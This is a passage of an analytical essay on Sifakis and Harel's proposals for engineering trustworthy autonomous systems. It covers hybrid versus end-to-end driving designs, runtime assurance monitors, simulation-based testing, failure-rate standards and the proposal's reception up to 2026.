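The 2023 paper is harder to reconcile with them. Sifakis and Harel argue that machines lack common sense, citing a report that Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They say no human could make this error, because people know that traffic lights are not in the sky. People can also recognise a stop sign partly covered with snow by comparing it with their concept of a stop sign, whereas a network has to be trained on signs in every kind of weather. Sifakis and Harel propose to test machines with a "replacement game", which a machine passes if an observer cannot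 tell that it has taken a person's place in a large organisation. That is close to a definition of human-level AI, at least for that job. They do not state which aspects of general intelligence a given job requires, which would remove the tension.

The moon is a poor example of a problem that needs common sense. Waymo uses maps that show the positions of traffic lights, and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Such a map would have exposed the mistake, and lidar might have too.

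Sifakis and Harel's view of what machine learning can do has also dated quickly. They wrote that it works only from the bottom up, from sensor data to concepts, and cited "poor progress" in natural language analysis as a sign of how hard it would be to add common sense. Large language models have made that evidence obsolete. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to interpret situations far outside the driving system's usual training. Waymo's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision, one of the situations that worried Harel and colleagues in 2020. The model gets its background knowledge from training, not from a hand-written ontology.

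However, Waymo finds these models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. The models supply hints, while faster components combine the sensor data and control the vehicle. This supports dividing the work between different kinds of component, although here both kinds use machine learning. The need for hand-built parts now depends more on what engineers can guarantee about learned systems than on what those systems can do.

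### The case for end-to-end learning

Some of Waymo's competitors want to remove the hand-designed stages. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

The best argument for training the whole system together is that every hand-designed stage can discard useful information. A list of objects and speeds may leave out a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, and no later component can recover it. A system trained as a whole learns from the data what to keep. Waymo gives much the same reason for merging its modules. Developers of an end-to-end system also don't have to define where a clean road becomes a sandy one, and they can improve the system with more data and computing power without redesigning the connections between its parts. Advocates can also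 argue that hybrid designs offer weaker guarantees than they appear to, since the rules usually depend on learned perception.

Sifakis and Harel reply that end-to-end systems are unlikely to be accepted because they "preclude trustworthiness guarantees". Engineers cannot explain or verify such a system's decisions, but a hybrid design lets them use a large body of knowledge about safe decision-making. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai similarly told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios notes that strict safety standards would favour Waymo because of its head start, but that rapid advances in AI could still prove the company wrong.

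"Preclude" is too strong, because developers can put a protective wrapper around an end-to-end network, although the result is a hybrid. They can also offer statistical evidence of safety, as Waymo has done for its own hybrid system. Sifakis and Harel doubt that autonomous systems will reach the confidence expected of aircraft, which they put at one failure in a billion hours of flight. Their own approach therefore offers some assurance rather than certainty.

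The more dependable advantage of a hybrid design is that engineers have a better chance of tracing an error to one component and correcting it there. If they retrain an end-to-end network to remove the same error, any part of its behaviour may change, so they have to test all of it again.

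## The authors' 2023 paper and the response to the proposal

In April 2023, Sifakis and Harel published a longer paper without Marron and described it as a continuation of the earlier work. They now proposed designs, chiefly for driverless cars, whereas the 2020 paper had mostly set out problems. But they had become more pessimistic about what any design could guarantee.

### Knowledge, goals and maps

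Sifakis and Harel keep five functions but replace the fifth, self-adaptation, with *knowledge management*. The agent has a repository of concepts, such as "car" and "pedestrian", and facts about them, like the top speed of a particular type of car. Knowledge management supplies these facts to the other functions, which helps the vehicle predict what a nearby car might do. It also adds new concepts and goals when the agent meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

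Only adding concepts and goals corresponds to self-adaptation. Engineers can start by filling the repository by hand and let the machine extend it later. The new version does not explain how a machine would form a useful new concept, which Sifakis and Harel consider probably the most difficult problem. They also define autonomy more strictly, as achieving goals "without human intervention", whereas the 2020 definition allowed a little intervention.

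The functions run in a repeating cycle, which might last a tenth of a second for safe driving. A three-hour trip would then take 108,000 cycles, so the agent has to pursue goals on very different time scales at once. Sifakis and Harel sort these goals into three layers and give each layer its own map. For the factory vehicle, the layers might look like this:

| Goals | Examples | Map |
|---|---|---|
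| Short-term | Keep clear of a worker; stay on the planned path | The immediate surroundings, updated in real time |
| Medium-term | Cross a junction; overtake a slow forklift | Lanes, junctions and the traffic rules that apply there |
| Long-term | Complete the delivery; save battery power | The whole network of routes |

Medium-term goals, such as overtaking, are the hardest because the vehicle has to meet them safely while other vehicles behave unpredictably. Engineers can often meet short-term goals with established control theory, and long-term goals have no tight deadlines.

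The layers let engineers verify one task at a time, such as collision avoidance or the procedure for overtaking. Engineers still have to make the layers work together, because a manoeuvre that requires acceleration could conflict with keeping the vehicle on its path. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had proposed a similar architecture years earlier, and Sifakis and Harel know of no full application beyond "modest demonstrations".

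Engineers would use relative verification within this structure, assuming that the learned parts are correct. Suppose they prove that the factory vehicle stops for every person its vision network detects. If the network misses one person in 100,000 encounters, and each of 1,000 vehicles has 100 encounters a day, the assumption fails about once a day. The proof is still useful because engineers know to look for the cause of a failure in the network or the hardware, not in the braking logic.

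### Runtime assurance

Safety engineers traditionally list everything that could go wrong and design a response to each item. Sifakis and Harel argue that this does not scale to autonomous systems. They cite an analysis of driverless vehicles that identified 176 types of hazard, and engineers would also have to consider how these combine. *Runtime assurance* monitors a system for the effects of danger, so engineers do not have to predict every cause.

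The main system, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, controls the vehicle. A trusted monitor checks its output against a few essential properties, such as a minimum distance from people. If it detects a violation, a switch hands control to a simpler system that engineers have built from explicit models and validated. This backup provides minimal service, perhaps by moving slowly to the edge of the yard. The switch returns control to the main system when the monitor detects that it has recovered. In the older Simplex design, as Sifakis and Harel describe it, the machine goes to a safe state and shuts down.

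The monitor has to react early enough for the backup to help. Suppose the factory vehicle is travelling at 4 metres per second, switching to the backup takes half a second, and the backup slows the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second. The vehicle covers 2 metres before braking begins and another 4 metres (4²/(2 × 2)) before it stops. To keep it a metre away from a person, the monitor must act when that person is still 7 metres away.

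The protective wrapper of 2020 only restricts the learned component's decisions. Runtime assurance also specifies what takes over, but engineers then have to design a backup that is safe wherever it might be needed. Like a proof, runtime assurance covers only what somebody has specified, so a monitor would not detect the golf cart's track in the grass.

### Testing the whole system

By 2023, Sifakis and Harel no longer counted on formal verification for a whole system. That left simulation and testing, for which they proposed an architecture with three components.

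A *simulator* moves vehicles and people step by step across a map. A *scenario generator* controls events in the simulation, for example by sending a forklift across the factory vehicle's path just as a worker steps out. A *monitor* checks each run against the specification and sends the results back to the generator, which can then look for riskier situations. Some properties must hold at every step, such as staying a metre away from people, while others must be met within a time limit, such as completing a delivery in ten minutes.

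The monitor needs rules in a precise logical language. A rule that every vehicle must wait at every stop sign covers any number of vehicles and signs. In a simulation with three vehicles and two signs, software would expand this rule into six specific rules and turn them into a small state machine that follows the run and flags violations.

This requires the simulator to report exactly where everything is and what it is doing. Sifakis and Harel point out that industrial simulators often run on video-game platforms, which are designed more for realistic images than for this information. A simplified account is risky too, because it may omit weather that is absent from the traffic rules but affects braking.

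The scenario generator also needs a way to choose which situations to try and when to stop. Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping situations in which the same vehicles constrain one another. Three vehicles following each other in a lane could count as a single case if their speeds and positions are close enough. They admit, however, that it is not clear how to define coverage for autonomous systems, so engineers can use their architecture to run tests but not to determine how many are enough.

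Grouping also assumes that a vehicle treats similar situations alike. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) reports that AI driving systems that succeed in a difficult simulated scenario can fail in an easier one, with fewer obstacles or larger gaps between vehicles. This contradicts a closely related assumption, but it does not directly refute metamorphic testing, because an easier scenario is not an equivalent one. It does give engineers good reason to check supposedly equivalent cases, which reduces the time grouping can save.

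### How much autonomy to aim for

Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers can reach the aircraft standard of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and testing alone could hardly show that a vehicle meets it. By the 3/r formula used earlier for miles, the test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 10,000 vehicles running day and night. If nobody can prove the safety of the whole system either, a vehicle could meet the standard without anyone being able to show it.

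Human drivers also fall far short of this standard. At an average of 30 miles per hour, one fatal crash per 100 million miles is one per 3.3 million hours or so, about 300 times the aircraft rate. A driverless vehicle could be much safer than a person and still fall far short of the aircraft standard, so missing that standard is a weak reason to keep a person in control.

Sifakis and Harel nevertheless conclude that "we should probably limit our ambitions for total autonomy" and divide the work between people and machines, though they leave open the possibility that new methods could make systems correct by construction. Sharing the work can also be difficult. They call it "a very risky idea" to have a driver supervise a car's autopilot, as they say Level 3 of the SAE scale requires, because the driver needs enough information and time to understand the situation before taking over. Waymo's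 vehicles avoid this sudden handover because they keep driving and ask a remote human only for help.

They most fear the "massive replacement of responsible and accountable human operators" in critical decisions. They do not believe that the threat is computers plotting to take over society, but they give no argument against that possibility. They worry that institutions under economic pressure will accept machine-generated predictions that nobody understands, for doubtful gains in performance. A manufacturer can still be liable for what its machine does, but a court that can question a human operator about a decision may get no comparable explanation from a neural network.

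### Reviewers and audiences

The 2020 paper's reviewers were well qualified and likely to be sympathetic. Harel submitted it through a PNAS route that let academy members choose their own reviewers. The journal names the reviewers as Carl Chang of Iowa State University, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. Harel and colleagues cite work by all three. They use Chang's research to support the claim that software engineering needs a paradigm shift, and they present Damm's traffic sequence charts, a formal notation for traffic scenarios, as progress towards better specifications. Vardi co-wrote a 2019 conference paper with Harel, Marron and others about combining hand-written specifications with machine learning.

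The journal discloses the collaboration with Vardi. It does not mention that Damm and Harel published a paper together in 2001, which may have been too long ago to count. Approval from these three is weak evidence that the wider field accepted the proposal, though none of this shows that the reviews were lenient.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis published the abridged version in the January/February 2022 issue of *IEEE Design & Test*, a magazine for engineers. It omits the five hybrid designs but adds situations a driverless vehicle might face, such as a passenger's medical emergency, abuse by people inside or outside the vehicle, and an argument after a minor collision.

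Harel also discussed the paper in an interview, Hayadan's *artificial intelligence, autonomous cars and understanding the "music" of speech*. He doubted that anyone would accept a pacemaker controlled by a learning system without proof that it made the right decisions. He described two people chatting beside a pedestrian crossing, one of whom leans slightly to the side. A human driver can usually tell whether she is reaching into her pocket or about to cross, and Harel said that nobody knew how to give a machine this intuition. Waymo's crash record suggests that its vehicles either have learned some of this intuition or can drive safely without it.

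In 2023, Sifakis gave a keynote at Design, Automation and Test in Europe (DATE), an engineering conference. Its abstract, in DATE's *W10.S1 Opening & Keynote*, closely follows the 2023 paper. He and Harel also organised a panel with members from the US defence research agency DARPA, Intel, Bosch, the Fraunhofer research organisation and two universities. According to DATE's *W10.S4 Panel on Autonomous Systems Design*, one question was whether total autonomy was viable. The authors could evidently bring industry and academia together for a discussion, but that is much less than the joint programme they had called for.

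There appears to be no published critique of the proposal, and independent work that adopts it is hard to find. The bibliographic database OpenAlex lists only two citations of the 2020 paper, which must be an undercount because its authors alone have cited it in at least three later works. The lack of criticism does not imply agreement, because critics have few specific results to dispute in a paper that reports no experiments and proposes that others build something.

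### Has anyone built the foundation?

In 2023, Sifakis and Harel indicated that nobody had yet built the foundation, writing that it would "no doubt require time and effort to build". In September 2026, Sifakis wrote that AI provides the building blocks of intelligent systems but not the engineering principles for designing them reliably.

Some parts of the proposed foundation already exist separately. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, maintains OpenDRIVE, a shared format for road maps, and OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing what happens in a driving simulation. These let developers exchange tests, as the foundation was meant to do. But OpenDRIVE dates from 2006 and the first full version of OpenSCENARIO from early 2020, so neither is a result of the PNAS paper. Both formats also describe road traffic, so they are of little use to the developer of a hospital robot.

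The closest recent parallel is *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop that Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck, Angelo Ferrando and Rafael Cardoso organised in June 2024. About 30 people spent five days cataloguing challenges and drawing up a plan to solve them. They concluded that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved", which supports the diagnosis in "Autonomics". The workshop grew out of two series of meetings, on formal methods and on software agents, so it is not evidence that the call for autonomics had any influence. Apart from the organisers, the report lists 27 participants, only one of whom worked for a company.

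The participants also said that some of the challenges could already be tackled with techniques that academics know well but engineers do not regularly use. The 2020 paper largely overlooks this problem, although a new foundation would not help much if engineers did not use it either.

One of their case studies is directly relevant to the methods proposed in 2023. It covered 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Engineers verified the software before running it and added monitors to check it during operation. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, which is encouraging for runtime assurance. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not allow for the limits of the physical hardware, so physical tests are needed as well as simulation.

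Independent certification has made uneven progress. Harel and colleagues complained that some authorities let manufacturers certify their own driverless vehicles, and blamed a lack of standards. In 2023, Sifakis and Harel said that self-certification should be only a "temporary stopgap". But carmakers in the United States have certified their own compliance with federal safety standards since the 1960s, so new standards for autonomous vehicles would not necessarily end the practice. The European Union requires a public authority to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and in 2022 it adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

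### Sifakis's position in 2026

Sifakis now argues that engineers need to know how a machine reaches its decisions as well as what it does. A vehicle that runs a red light may not have known the rule, or may have known it and given priority to something else, and observers cannot tell which from its behaviour. He therefore centres his design on an explicit knowledge base of the agent's goals, norms and values. Engineers could then define an irresponsible act as one that the agent performs while knowing that its norms forbid it, and inspect the knowledge base to check whether a given act was irresponsible.

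He gives a real example of the deadlock that he and Harel had imagined at a four-way stop. A fleet of autonomous vehicles blocked an intersection for hours, he reports, because each was following its own route-planning logic. He calls formal validation of such systems "impossible", a stronger term than the 2023 paper's "not feasible". He also says that safety-critical tasks need a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components cannot currently achieve. That rate is ten times higher than the aircraft figure, but still about 30 times lower than the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers.

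Parts of his description of AI are out of date. He writes that today's agents can "reserve a restaurant table or summarize a document", but they now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also sees a shift away from end-to-end designs, although Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are still pursuing them. His point about reliability in the physical world does not depend on either claim.

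Sifakis concludes that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify how it reasons. Taken literally, this would rule out today's driverless taxis, whatever their crash record. People cannot inspect a human driver's reasoning either. Sifakis replies that humans, unlike machines, share a system of values and can be punished. But regulators can fine a manufacturer or withdraw its permit, which gives the company a reason to make its vehicles safe.
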